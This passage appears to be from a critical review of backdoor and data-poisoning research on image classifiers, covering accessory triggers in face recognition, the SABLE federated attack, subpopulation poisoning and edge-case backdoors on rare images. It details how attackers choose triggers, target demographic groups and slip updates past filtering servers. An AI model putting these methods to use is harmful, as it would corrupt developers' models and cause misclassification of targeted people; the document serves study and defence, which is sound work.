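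In DenseNet, moving the accessory off the face did not always make the attack less successful. Sunglasses worked 100% of the time on the neck, compared with 95% on the face, and the bandana's success rate fell only from 98% to 95%. But accuracy on clean photographs fell from 98% to 82% with the sunglasses and from 94% to 64% with the bandana. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network can't make much use of an object off the face, it instead links facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target label, and so gives that label to clean photographs with similar features. Assigning the target label too often also raises the attack success rate, so the DenseNet figures are weak evidence that the network learned to recognise sunglasses on a neck.

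Placement seems to explain the results for these networks, but that explanation may depend on how the networks were built. Their earlier layers had learned to tell faces apart and stayed fixed during the attack, so those layers may have discarded much of what lay outside the face. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data might learn to use an earring. Chen and colleagues trained one from scratch but tested only glasses.

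### When similar objects set off the backdoor

To measure false activation, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories other than the trigger, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. In networks with the bandana backdoor, more than half of these accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often.

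The sunglasses backdoor was much more specific. The 26 accessories set it off 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This specificity depended on the clean data, in which three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses. When the experimenters removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

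The same kind of poison can therefore plant a backdoor triggered by one pair of sunglasses or by almost anything worn on the head, depending on which accessories appear in the correctly labelled photographs. Without the eyeglass wearers, the network was not penalised in training for learning the broader trigger. This may also explain why Chen and colleagues found that the wrong glasses never set off their backdoor, since some of the 1,283 people in their data from YouTube videos presumably wore glasses and were labelled correctly.

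An attacker can reduce false activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of people wearing similar objects to the training data. When Wenger and colleagues added photographs of the volunteers in five other bandanas, false activations fell sharply, though not to zero. The attacker's aims still conflict, because the object has to be unusual enough that few people set off the backdoor by accident but common enough that wearing it attracts no attention. If the attacker wants every pair of sunglasses to work, correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses contradict the rule the attacker wants the model to learn, just as correctly labelled green cars do when green cars are the trigger.

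If the trigger is an ordinary accessory, a defender can also guess it. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for identifying triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat in a compromised network. The right accessory was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

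### Triggers already present in public data

An attacker may be able to use existing photographs instead of taking new ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), apparently an earlier version of *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, builds on the idea that public collections such as ImageNet already contain many photographs that show another object besides the labelled one. It describes a method for finding such objects on a large scale and identifying the classes each could be used to attack. The attacker can then poison the data by changing the labels of photographs that contain the chosen object. Models trained on this data behaved like models trained on photographs that researchers had collected by hand for backdoor research.

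The method would help an attacker who can change labels in a dataset but can't add images to it. Relabelling also has an advantage over adding images, because it also removes correct examples. If a dataset has 100 photographs with the object and the attacker relabels 50, there is one poisoned photograph for every correct one. Adding 50 poisoned photographs instead would give only one for every two correct ones.

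### Accessories added by an editing model

*Beyond Corner Patches* (March 2026) used sunglasses to poison a federated classifier that sorts portraits by hair colour (black, blond, brown or grey). Eight participants with 1,000 images each took part in every round. Two were attackers, each with 300 portraits to which an editing model had added sunglasses. The attackers labelled all of these "black hair".

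The attack, called SABLE, also changes what the attackers' copies of the model minimize:

loss = L_class + λ_sep × L_sep + λ_reg × L_reg.

L_class is the usual classification loss, with true labels for clean portraits and the target label for edited ones. L_sep is max(0, δ − d²), where d is the distance between the network's internal descriptions of a portrait with and without the sunglasses, and δ is a fixed margin. L_sep pushes the two descriptions apart until d² reaches δ. L_reg is the average squared difference between an attacker's parameters and those of the joint model, which keeps the update from looking unusual to the server. The two λs weight the last two terms. The attackers also avoid changing the parameters that matter most for clean images.

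Most of SABLE's additions were unnecessary when the server used plain averaging. In ResNet-18, SABLE's attack success rate was 81.3%, compared with 77.2% for a simpler attack that trained on the poisoned portraits without scaling up the updates. The results varied by about five points, so this gap means little, and in VGG-16 both attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. The extra terms helped when the server combined only updates that were close to one another. Against that defence, SABLE's success rate in ResNet-18 was 84.5%, compared with 52.1% for the simpler attack, but the model's accuracy on clean portraits was also lower with SABLE (79.5% compared with 89.9%).

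The experimenters repeated the attack on German traffic signs, using a small blue cap just above a stop sign as the trigger. Even simple poisoning succeeded 96.6% of the time with plain averaging. These simple attacks are closer to pooled training than the 2018 green-car experiments were, since those used scaled updates, but the attackers still controlled a quarter of the participants.

A follow-up, *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026), varied only the colour of the accessory. It again used federated learning and the four hair colours, this time with ten participants, two of them attackers. Each attacker had 300 portraits with an edited-in mask or pair of sunglasses, either black or white. The attackers tried to make the model label black hair as blond, or blond hair as black. The table gives the attack success rates, first for simple poisoning without a defence and then for SABLE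 against a server that filters updates.

| Setting | Accessory | Target label | Black version | White version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Mask | Blond | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| No defence | Sunglasses | Blond | 87.9% | 94.1% |
| No defence | Mask | Black | 99.9% | 91.3% |
| No defence | Sunglasses | Black | 96.6% | 93.0% |
| SABLE, filtering server | Mask | Blond | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| SABLE, filtering server | Sunglasses | Blond | 90.1% | 96.9% |
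| SABLE, filtering server | Mask | Black | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| SABLE, filtering server | Sunglasses | Black | 97.7% | 94.9% |

The white mask had a higher success rate for the blond target, and the black mask for the black target, in all eight comparisons. This rules out the simplest explanation, that one colour is easier for the network to detect, because the better colour changes with the target. Herath and colleagues put the advantage at about 3–7%, but the gaps in the table range from 2.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The largest gap is weak evidence because the black mask's success rate in that row had a standard deviation of 35 points.

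It is less clear that colour makes the backdoor itself stronger. A clean hair-colour classifier might already be more likely to predict "black" when the portrait includes a large black mask, and "blond" when the mask is white. Poisoning would then have to change the classifier's predictions less for the matching label. Herath and colleagues give no results for a clean model on the same edited portraits, which would show how much of the gap exists before any poisoning. They also tested only two accessory colours and two target labels.

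### Does an edited-in accessory count?

An accessory edited into the training images fits the definition of a semantic-attribute backdoor only if the real accessory also sets off the backdoor.

Wenger and colleagues tested whether a backdoor trained on pasted accessories would respond to real ones, using centralized training. They photographed their sunglasses and bandana against a blank background, pasted the cut-out objects onto clean portraits, and used these images as poison. Accessories that people actually wore then triggered the backdoor about as often as pasted ones did, so the network had evidently learned something about the objects and was not relying on traces of the pasting. However, the pasted and worn sunglasses were the same pair, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor made with one pair would work with another.

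SABLE leaves open whether a worn accessory would trigger the backdoor, because its test images were also made with the editing model and it left worn accessories to future work. The clean portraits never went through that model, so any faint trace it leaves would predict the false label just as well as the sunglasses do. The colour results suggest that the visible accessory has some influence, since any trace would presumably be much the same in black and white versions, but this could be ordinary hair-colour recognition. *FIDA* has a similar gap. It claims that its make-up and accessory triggers would still work in uncontrolled photographs, but concedes that their surviving compression and blur does not establish this.

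An experimenter could test the classifier on photos of people wearing real sunglasses. They could also have the editing model make a harmless change to a portrait without sunglasses, such as replacing the background, and check whether the target label appears. If only edited portraits set off the backdoor, the trigger is a hidden pattern that the editing model adds, and the sunglasses only disguise it.

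Some physical triggers fall outside the definition even when nobody edits the image. Few people wear white tape or coloured dots on their faces, so these triggers are more like the Post-it on the stop sign than a natural attribute. Abbasi and colleagues classify all the objects used by Wenger and colleagues as patch triggers, which fits the tape and dots better than the sunglasses and bandana.

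## Subpopulation poisoning

In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the classifier makes mistakes on one natural group of inputs, such as people over 60, and behaves normally on the rest. The attack requires no accessory or edited image. Jagielski, Hand and Oprea introduced it in a 2019 workshop paper, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, and considered it relevant to finance and to tasks where fairness matters. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) report most of the experiments in a longer paper with the same title, and describe the attack as lying between a targeted attack on one input and an availability attack on all of them. Their experiments and the follow-up studies by other researchers all use centralized training.

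### The filter function and the two kinds of damage

The attacker picks out the group with a filter function F, where F(x) = 1 if the input x belongs to the group and F(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The group can be green cars, everything green, or an unnamed set of similar images. The attacker uses F to choose the poisoned examples, and an experimenter uses it to measure the damage. The classifier never computes F, so it has to learn the group's boundary from the examples.

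Let f_clean be the model trained on the clean data and f_poisoned the model trained on the same data plus the poison. For an input x with true label y, drawn from the ordinary data distribution,

target damage = Pr[f_poisoned(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1] − Pr[f_clean(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 1]

collateral damage = Pr[f_poisoned(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0] − Pr[f_clean(x) ≠ y | F(x) = 0].

If the clean model misclassifies 5% of the group and the poisoned model 45%, the target damage is 40%. The attacker wants high target damage, low collateral damage and few poisoned examples. If the group makes up a fraction w of the data, overall accuracy falls by

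w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker has an auxiliary dataset, a separate sample from the same distribution as the training data. Jagielski and colleagues consider this realistic because public datasets exist for many tasks. The attacker doesn't know the model, the training procedure or the training set, and can't alter inputs at test time.

Their experiments give the attacker a generous sample of data. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images evenly between the developer and the attacker. With UTKFace, a collection of face photographs used for gender classification, each side received 7,000 images and 6,054 were left for testing. An attacker who collects photographs independently would probably have fewer, and those would match the developer's data less closely.

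### FeatureMatch and ClusterMatch

Jagielski and colleagues give two methods for building the filter. FeatureMatch uses annotations that describe the inputs in more detail than the class labels do. A gender-classification dataset might also record each person's age and race, and annotations for CIFAR-10 could include the colour of every car. The attacker chooses a combination of annotations, and F(x) = 1 for inputs that have it. A green-car attack would use FeatureMatch, but they mention car colour only as an illustration. Their FeatureMatch experiments used faces and UCI Adult, a set of census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

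ClusterMatch needs no annotations. Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and images that the network treats alike tend to have similar representations. The attacker trains a network on the auxiliary data, records the representations at one layer, and reduces each to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the representations vary most. The k-means algorithm then finds k cluster centres and assigns each image to the nearest one. The attacker chooses one cluster, and F(x) = 1 when its centre is the nearest one to x.

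Most experiments used 100 clusters. Changing this to 50, 200 or 400 made little difference to the damage, but with 400 some clusters had no images in the test set.

The algorithm chooses the groups, which is a drawback for the attacker. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants to disrupt street sign recognition could look through the clusters for one that suits this aim and is easy to attack. People can often roughly interpret the clusters. One UTKFace cluster consisted mainly of older white men. Another was mostly men with beards or darker skin, and perhaps included some white men photographed in dim light.

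### Label flipping

After choosing the group, the attacker can create poisoned examples by label flipping. The attacker takes members of the group from the auxiliary data, gives them all the same false label and adds them to the training set without changing the images. The attacker adds r × m examples, where m is the number of group members already in the training set and r is the poison-to-group ratio, which the paper writes as α. With 100 correctly labelled members and r = 2, the attacker adds 200.

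The false labels cause the target damage, and the filter limits the collateral damage. If the network can separate the group from everything else, it can learn the false label for that group alone. This isn't possible for every group. A linear classifier, for example, divides the classes with a straight boundary, so it may be unable to misclassify a certain group without also changing its predictions for many other points.

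Label flipping is a fairly weak attack. Jagielski and colleagues also tried to increase the damage by adjusting the pixels of the poisoned images. They tested this on ten UTKFace groups with r = 1, training only the last layer of the network. Average target damage rose from 8.4% with label flipping alone to 38.6% with the best adjustment method, which took 5.4 hours per attack. When every layer was retrained, that method was too slow to run, and a faster one reduced the damage from 23.5% to 18.2%.

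### Which method finds easier groups

ClusterMatch generally did more damage than FeatureMatch. The table compares them on UTKFace, using a VGG16 model with only its last layer trained on the faces. FeatureMatch defined the groups by race and age band.

| Poison-to-group ratio | FeatureMatch, worst group | ClusterMatch, worst group | FeatureMatch, mean of five worst | ClusterMatch, mean of five worst |
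|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 22.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 22.2% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 55.6% | 19.2% | 33.5% |

At r = 2, ClusterMatch clearly outperforms FeatureMatch, with 55.6% target damage on its worst group compared with 40% for FeatureMatch. At the lower ratios, it does no better than FeatureMatch on these two measures. On the census records, the five worst ClusterMatch groups suffered more damage than the five worst FeatureMatch groups at every ratio.

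Part of the difference may come from how the groups were selected. The "worst" groups are those with the highest measured damage, chosen from 100 clusters for ClusterMatch but from at most 20 groups for FeatureMatch (five races times four age bands). The five worst of 100 would tend to score higher than the five worst of 20 even if both methods produced equally vulnerable groups on average, particularly when each group has few test images and the scores are noisy.

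### Groups that the network already separates

A more informative comparison keeps the number of clusters fixed and changes only the layer. Jagielski and colleagues made 100 clusters of CIFAR-10 images at each of six stages of a small network and attacked them with r = 1. Average target damage for the five worst groups was 18.7% with clusters based on the raw input and 32.7% with clusters based on the last layer. Damage generally rose with depth.

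They conclude that attacks are more effective when they use representations that are more useful to the model. By the last layer, the network has arranged images by what matters for its predictions, so it already represents the images in a cluster as similar to one another and different from the rest. Changing the label of that cluster requires only a small change to the network. Clustering raw pixels might instead group a ship with a bird because both have a blue background.

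This example also suggests another explanation, that a cluster of raw images probably contains several classes, so one label can't be wrong for all of them, which limits the possible damage. But last-layer clusters should contain mostly one class.

A separate experiment avoids this problem. Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew, an existing clean-label attack on chosen test images, to target 30 CIFAR-10 images at a time. The targets were either random images from one class or images from one cluster within a class. Over 24 attacks of each kind, the attack succeeded on 13.4% of the clustered targets and 7.2% of the random ones. This is better evidence that a network tends to change its predictions for a cluster together, because every set of targets came from a single class and both methods had the same number of tries.

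Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for properties that predict how easy a group is to attack. They used linear classifiers, with synthetic points and the census records, and a stronger attack than label flipping. For each group, they measured the smallest number of poisoned points that made the classifier wrong about half of it. They compared this with the group's size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and a fourth quantity,

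loss difference = loss of the best model that gets the group wrong − loss of the clean model,

with both losses measured on the clean training data. "Best" here means the lowest loss among the models they generated that misclassify at least half of the group.

Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. When this difference is small, a model can be wrong about the group and still right about nearly everything else, so the clean data do little to counteract the poison. This is a more exact version of the idea that the group is already separate. The finding also counts against Jagielski and colleagues' simpler hypothesis that a group is easier to attack when the model is less confident about it. A group can lie close to the boundary between classes and still be hard to attack because it has many correctly classified neighbours.

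A subpopulation's description in words was a poor predictor of how much poison an attack needed. Among female clerical workers in the census data, attacking the group recorded as "Unmarried" took poison equal to 2% of the clean training set, while attacking the group recorded as "Not In Family" took 7%. The two groups were of similar size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Rose and colleagues did not test images or neural networks, but they suggest that their result may carry over if a network's representations preserve the relevant distances.

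Groups that a person would name may therefore be harder to attack than clusters. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested such groups on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with networks that predicted gender. They defined groups by hair colour, age, skin tone, beard and build, and flipped the labels of images already in the training set. Target damage averaged only 9% for the smallest groups, which had a few hundred images each. For groups with about 3% of the training data, target damage in the largest models reached about 25% on CelebA and 80% on the census records.

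Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the census groups are more vulnerable because the records state education and gender directly, while a network must infer hair colour or age from pixels. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this remains a guess, but it fits the results for clusters. It also suggests that green cars could be a fairly hard group to attack, since separating green cars from red ones does little to help a network tell cars from trucks.

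The best ClusterMatch results also depend on knowing something about the victim's network. In a larger CIFAR-10 network based on VGG16, the five worst clusters had an average target damage of 61.6% at r = 1. When Jagielski and colleagues found the clusters with a different architecture, ResNet50, the figure fell to 15.7%. It also stayed at about 16% whether r was 0.5 or 2, which is odd if the poison caused all of the damage. They conclude that knowing the architecture is helpful but not necessary, which is fair, but an attacker who knows nothing about the network should expect damage closer to 16% than to 62%.

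### Collateral damage

For the five most damaged clusters at r = 1, average collateral damage on CIFAR-10 was 1.4% in the small network and 1.3% in the larger one. On UTKFace it was 0.3% when only the last layer was trained and 2.9% when all layers were, and on the census records it was 1.4%. On film reviews, one of the two models did 0.29 percentage points better outside the group after poisoning, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little.

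These percentages are small, but they apply to far more images than the target damage does, so most of the extra mistakes can fall outside the targeted group. If 10,000 test images are divided into 100 clusters, the average cluster has 100 images. With 32.7% target damage and 1.4% collateral damage, the poisoned CIFAR-10 model would make about 33 extra mistakes inside a targeted cluster of that size and 139 outside it.

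Overall accuracy falls by about 1.7 percentage points in this example. A developer would find that hard to notice without a clean model for comparison, and existing defences didn't reliably stop the attack in Jagielski and colleagues' tests. Measuring accuracy on the affected group would reveal the problem, but the developer would have to know which group to measure.

### Demographic groups

An attacker can use FeatureMatch to cause errors for people of a particular race, age or gender. In the census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at r = 2. In UTKFace, accuracy for white people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 percentage points. The easiest UTKFace group to attack was people over 60 in the dataset's "Other" category, which covers Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy for this group fell from 100% to 60%.

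The UTKFace networks took only pixels as input and had no access to the race or age annotations. Jagielski and colleagues infer that the networks had learned to recognise these demographic traits without being trained to, a behaviour that other researchers have identified as a privacy risk.

The fall from 100% to 60% is the most striking of these results and probably the least precise. Jagielski and colleagues report a 40% error on one UTKFace group after adding 12 poisoned images, and this is presumably the same group. At ratios of 0.5 to 2 poisoned images per correctly labelled one, the group would have between 6 and 24 correctly labelled images among the 7,000 training images. The test set would then contain roughly 5 to 21 people from the group. With five people, the fall would represent two extra mistakes, and the true accuracy after poisoning could be between about 15% and 95%. With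 20, it could still be between about 36% and 81%.

This group was also the worst of up to 20, and picking the most extreme result from several small samples tends to overstate the effect. The figure for white people aged 30 to 45 is less extreme but likely more reliable, because that group is presumably much larger.

### Any wrong label counts

Target damage counts all errors, whichever wrong class the model predicts. If an attacker labels green cars "bird" and the poisoned model classifies them as trucks, the target damage is the same as if it had classified them as birds. Attack success rate would count only the cars classified as birds. Since all the poisoned examples for a group have the same false label, most of the new errors probably have that label too, but target damage doesn't measure this.

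When there are only two possible labels, causing any error is the same as causing a specific one. Three of the four datasets that Jagielski and colleagues used have only two labels, and the fourth is CIFAR-10. Later papers often specify the false label. Rose and colleagues define success as the share of the group that receives a chosen label. *(A)iSpy* (2026), which describes malicious software that overwrites labels during training, uses "subpopulation attack" for making a model classify green cars as birds.

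None of the groups that Jagielski and colleagues attacked fell to zero accuracy, even with two poisoned examples for every correct one. The largest drop was about 74 percentage points, for one cluster in the larger CIFAR-10 network. One likely reason is that the training set still contained correctly labelled examples. Another may be that some groups contain more than one class. People over 60 include both men and women, and a classifier that labels all of them "male" is still right about the men. If two-fifths of a group were women, even a perfect attack would lower accuracy only to 60%. This might explain why damage to the worst UTKFace group was exactly 40% at all three ratios, although with so few test images that could easily be a coincidence. Green cars all belong to one class, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

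## Backdoors on rare images

Correctly labelled examples of a group counteract the poison, so an attacker might do better with images that are rare in the training data. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in an attack called the edge-case backdoor. It targets images that a person would find easy to classify and a clean model would normally get right, such as a passenger plane in one airline's colours. As with green cars, nobody has to alter the image at test time. All the paper's experiments simulate federated learning.

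### What counts as rare

Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples a p-edge-case set if P(x) ≤ p for every input x in it, where P is the probability distribution the inputs come from and p is a small positive number. The definition does not restrict the labels, so the attacker can choose false ones.

Taken literally, this definition excludes almost nothing. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 1/p different images can each have a probability above p. If p is one in a million, fewer than a million images are too common to qualify. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so about 10^7398 different images are possible. An ordinary photograph of a red car therefore counts as an edge case, because its exact arrangement of pixels almost never occurs twice. Southwest Airlines planes are rare because images of them have a small total probability as a group, but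 the definition doesn't mention groups.

The definition also includes images that never occur, because an input with probability zero satisfies P(x) ≤ p for every positive p. Wang and colleagues say they exclude p = 0 because inputs from outside the distribution are easier to detect than rare ones from inside it, but this restriction doesn't remove zero-probability inputs.

In practice they use a substitute, which measures how unusual an image looks to a trained network. The attacker runs ordinary images through the network and records each one's representation h at the second-to-last layer. The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture to these representations:

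q(h) = the sum over classes k of πₖ × N(h; μₖ, Σₖ).

A Gaussian mixture model describes the representations, with as many Gaussians as there are classes. Each Gaussian has a centre μₖ, a spread Σₖ and a share πₖ of the images. For any candidate image, the attacker computes ln q(h), the log of the model's density at the image's representation h. A very low value means that the image lies far from all the Gaussians, so the attacker can drop candidates that score too high.

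Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Digits from ARDIS, a dataset taken from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, have much lower densities than MNIST's test images.

The substitute makes more sense than the definition, because a low density means that few ordinary images resemble this one in the features the network uses. But the result depends on which network the attacker has, and the method doesn't set a boundary between rare and ordinary images.

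A low density also doesn't show that an image is easy for a person to label, or even that it belongs to the task. In the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of *Attack of the Tails*, one reviewer asked whether any data from outside MNIST, including CIFAR-10 photographs, would pass the same test. The reviewer called the construction of the rare set "loosely defined", which seems fair. For their experiments, Wang and colleagues picked the rare images by hand, looking for images that belong to the task but are unlike any in the dataset.

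### Planes, sevens and Cretan costumes

The three image experiments used different datasets and numbers of participants.

| Rare images | Ordinary data | Participants | Drawn per round | Rare training images | False label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Airlines planes | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10 | 784 | Truck |
| Swedish handwritten sevens | EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 66 | 1 |
| People in Cretan costume | ImageNet | 1,000 | 10 | 268 | One of 1,000 classes, at random |

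For the planes, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs from Google Images, shrank them to CIFAR-10's size and set 49 aside for testing. They added copies of every photograph rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so the 784 training images come from only 196 photographs. The sevens are a random tenth of the 660 in the ARDIS training set. For the costumes, Wang and colleagues report downloading 167 photographs but split only 100 of them, 67 for training and 33 for testing, before adding the same rotations. They don't account for the other 67.

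In the simplest version of the attack, data poisoning, the attacker replaces its own training data but otherwise trains exactly as honest participants do, without scaling its updates. When the attack began, the joint model's accuracy on the ordinary task was already 77.68% on CIFAR-10, 88% on EMNIST and 69.02% on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack works when 0.5–1% of participants are attackers, or one or two out of 200 on CIFAR-10. They also tried pools of four and ten attackers, and fixed schedules ranging from an attack every round to one every hundred rounds. Less frequent attacks took longer to plant the backdoor.

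The range of 0.5–1% fits the plane task better than the other two image tasks. In many of the CIFAR-10 and EMNIST experiments, one attacker took part every ten rounds. This attacker supplied 1% of all updates in the CIFAR-10 plane task, which had ten participants per round, and 0.33% in the EMNIST task, which had thirty. In the main ImageNet experiment, an attacker took part every four rounds and supplied 2.5% of updates.

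The paper gives the final success rates only as plotted curves, so exact values are hard to read. The CIFAR-10 plot for attacker pools of 0.5% to 5% has a scale from 50% to 80%, and the success rate on Southwest planes presumably ended in that range. The scale of the main ImageNet plot stops at 70%. Neither attack seems to have come close to the near-100% success rate that Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached with one scaled update.

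A rate of this size leaves some doubt about what the CIFAR-10 network learned, because three-quarters of the test images show planes rotated onto their sides or upside down. If the network had learned to label all rotated planes as trucks, it could score 75% without misclassifying a single upright Southwest plane. Nothing indicates that this happened, but ordinary CIFAR-10 training uses only crops and mirror images, so rotated planes are unusual whatever their airline. Separate results for upright Southwest planes and for rotated planes of other airlines would show what the network learned. The sevens need a different control, because some people's sevens look like ones and a clean network may already misclassify a few of the Swedish sevens.

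In 2019 Sun questioned whether federated backdoors were a serious threat, after finding that they worked less well when attackers made up under 1% of participants and that simple defences largely stopped them. Wang and colleagues reply that backdoors on rare images can succeed with so few attackers and a suitably designed attack can get past those defences.

Researchers still use the attack as a benchmark. *TASER* (2026) proposes a defence for drones that train a model together, and tests that defence against poisoned rare images with the same two networks for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST.

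### How much of the attacker's data should be rare?

The attacker trains a model on rare images with false labels and ordinary images with correct labels. The ordinary images keep the model accurate on the main task and make its update look less unusual.

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of rare images in the mixture and found that the attack was weak when there were too few. They say that all their attacks do well when more than half of the mixture is rare. This can't be a strict requirement, since their handwriting attack used a mixture of 66 Swedish sevens and 100 ordinary images, or 40% rare.

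Their results for purely rare data conflict. They report in the main text that it makes the CIFAR-10 attack weak, but in the appendix that it works slightly better than a mixture. In the appendix, they suggest that the plane backdoor is simply easy to plant, and instead justify mixing because purely rare data moves the attacker's model far from the joint one, which makes the update easier for a server to reject.

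Wang and colleagues think the mixture also explains why poisoned data alone had worked poorly in earlier studies. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' green-car experiment, backdoor images made up only 31% of the attacker's batches. This low share may have contributed, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The attacker had 784 plane images, compared with 27 images of green cars, and many of the plane experiments ran for 500 rounds, while the repeated green-car attack covered 100. Green cars may also resemble ordinary cars too closely, which would fit the better results for striped walls. No experiment varies only one of these factors.

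Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network's layers made the plane backdoor easier to plant, and halving it made the backdoor harder to plant. A developer could choose a smaller network for safety, but smaller networks were also less accurate on ordinary images.

An attacker who poisons a pooled dataset only has to decide how many rare images to add, because other contributors' images already supply the ordinary examples.

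### When honest participants have the same images

So far only the attacker had any rare images. Wang and colleagues also gave some to honest participants, with correct labels, which is the most informative test of whether rarity matters. They compared three divisions of the rare images:

- The attacker held all of them.
- The attacker held half, and about 2% of the honest participants shared the other half.
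- The attacker held a tenth, and about 5% of the honest participants shared the remaining nine-tenths.

The attack became less successful as honest participants held more of the images, in all three image tasks and in two text tasks. Wang and colleagues again plot the results without stating final rates, but they describe the attack as still "relatively strong" when the attacker held half of the images. They believe that honest training on correctly labelled rare images erases the backdoor.

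This explanation is plausible, but as honest participants receive more correct examples, the attacker also has fewer poisoned ones, down to a tenth of the original number. That reduction could account for some of the decline. A fourth test, in which the attacker held a tenth of the images and nobody held the rest, would separate the two effects.

A NeurIPS reviewer had expected a much lower success rate with the half-and-half division, which gave as many correct labels as false ones. The reviewer wondered whether the way the images were spread among participants explained the result.

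The participation schedule probably explains much of this. On CIFAR-10, the attacker took part in one round out of ten, while the server selected each honest participant in about one round out of twenty. Training therefore used each poisoned image about twice as often as each correctly labelled one. The table repeats this calculation for all three image tasks, assuming that every participant makes the same number of passes over its data and that the server weights all updates equally.

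| Ordinary data | Rounds with the attacker | Rounds with a given honest participant | Poisoned uses per correct use, attacker holds half | Poisoned uses per correct use, attacker holds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.2 |
| EMNIST | 10% | 0.9% | 11 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 25% | 1% | 25 | 2.8 |

On ImageNet, the poisoned images outnumbered the correct ones in training even when the attacker held only a tenth of the rare images. In centralized training, the model would see every image equally often, so the ratio of poisoned to correct images would be 1 in the half-and-half test and 0.11 in the one-tenth test for every dataset. The attack's survival in the half-and-half test is therefore weak evidence that a ratio of 1 would be enough in a pooled dataset. The attack's decline is more likely to carry over, because correct labels seem to have weakened the backdoor even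 though training used them less often than the false ones. In a pooled dataset, they would have more influence.

In the ImageNet version, it's also unclear what the correct label for a person in Cretan costume would be, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals and objects. An honest participant might label the photograph with some item of clothing, but a clean model that answered with a different item would not obviously be wrong. The planes and the sevens are better tests because "airplane" and "7" are plainly correct.

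### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues prove two results on how hard backdoors are to detect and a theorem that connects backdoors with adversarial examples. Roughly, if small changes to the rare images can make a network give them the attacker's labels, then a small change to the network's weights can make it give the unchanged images the same labels.

The theorem concerns fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Wang and colleagues assume that no layer's matrix can increase the norm (length) of its input vector. For a layer with weight matrix W, let xⱼ be the layer's input vector for image j. The images include all the ordinary ones and m rare ones.

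The theorem has two conditions. First, for every rare image there must be an alteration smaller than ε that makes the network return the attacker's label. Second, the lists xⱼ must be linearly independent, which means that no image's list is a weighted sum of the other images' lists. (The paper states this as a rank condition on the matrix that has these lists as its rows.) Then there is a new matrix W′ for that layer which leaves the network's answers on all the ordinary images unchanged, gives every rare image the attacker's label, and satisfies

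‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ.

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of lists. It is close to zero when the lists are nearly dependent.

The proof makes the layer treat each rare image as if someone had already altered it. Let eⱼ be the change that the alteration of rare image j makes to its list xⱼ, and let Δ = W′ − W. The new weights have to satisfy

Δxⱼ = 0 for every ordinary image,

Δxⱼ = Weⱼ for every rare image.

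The first line keeps the layer's output the same for ordinary images. The second line gives each rare image the output that its altered version would have had, and the unchanged later layers turn that output into the attacker's label. Because the lists are independent, these equations always have a solution. The bound comes from the smallest solution. No layer lengthens its input, so each eⱼ has length at most ε, and m of them together contribute at most ε√m. Solving the equations multiplies this by at most 1/ρ.

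The equations also give a lower bound. If rare image i and ordinary image j have nearly the same list, the layer must give very similar inputs different outputs, which takes a large change in the weights:

‖Δ‖ ≥ ‖Weᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

Wang and colleagues use this to justify attacking rare images, since these are presumably further from the ordinary ones. The justification applies only to backdoors built in this way.

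The independence condition is hard to meet. The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network receives 512 numbers per image, so at most 512 of these lists can be independent. The ordinary training images and the plane images together number 50,784, and a fully connected layer would need at least that many inputs to meet the condition for all of them. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that the condition holds in practice, because the activations of neural networks tend to be strongly correlated. Even where it holds, strong correlation makes ρ small, and the bound may then be too large to be useful.

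The condition also matters more than the theorem's informal description suggests. When the lists are independent, the equations have a solution for any choice of outputs. For example, one could require every Southwest plane to produce the same output as some real truck, and the later layers would then label it "truck". The condition is therefore enough to show that such weights exist, and adversarial examples only help to show that the change can be small.

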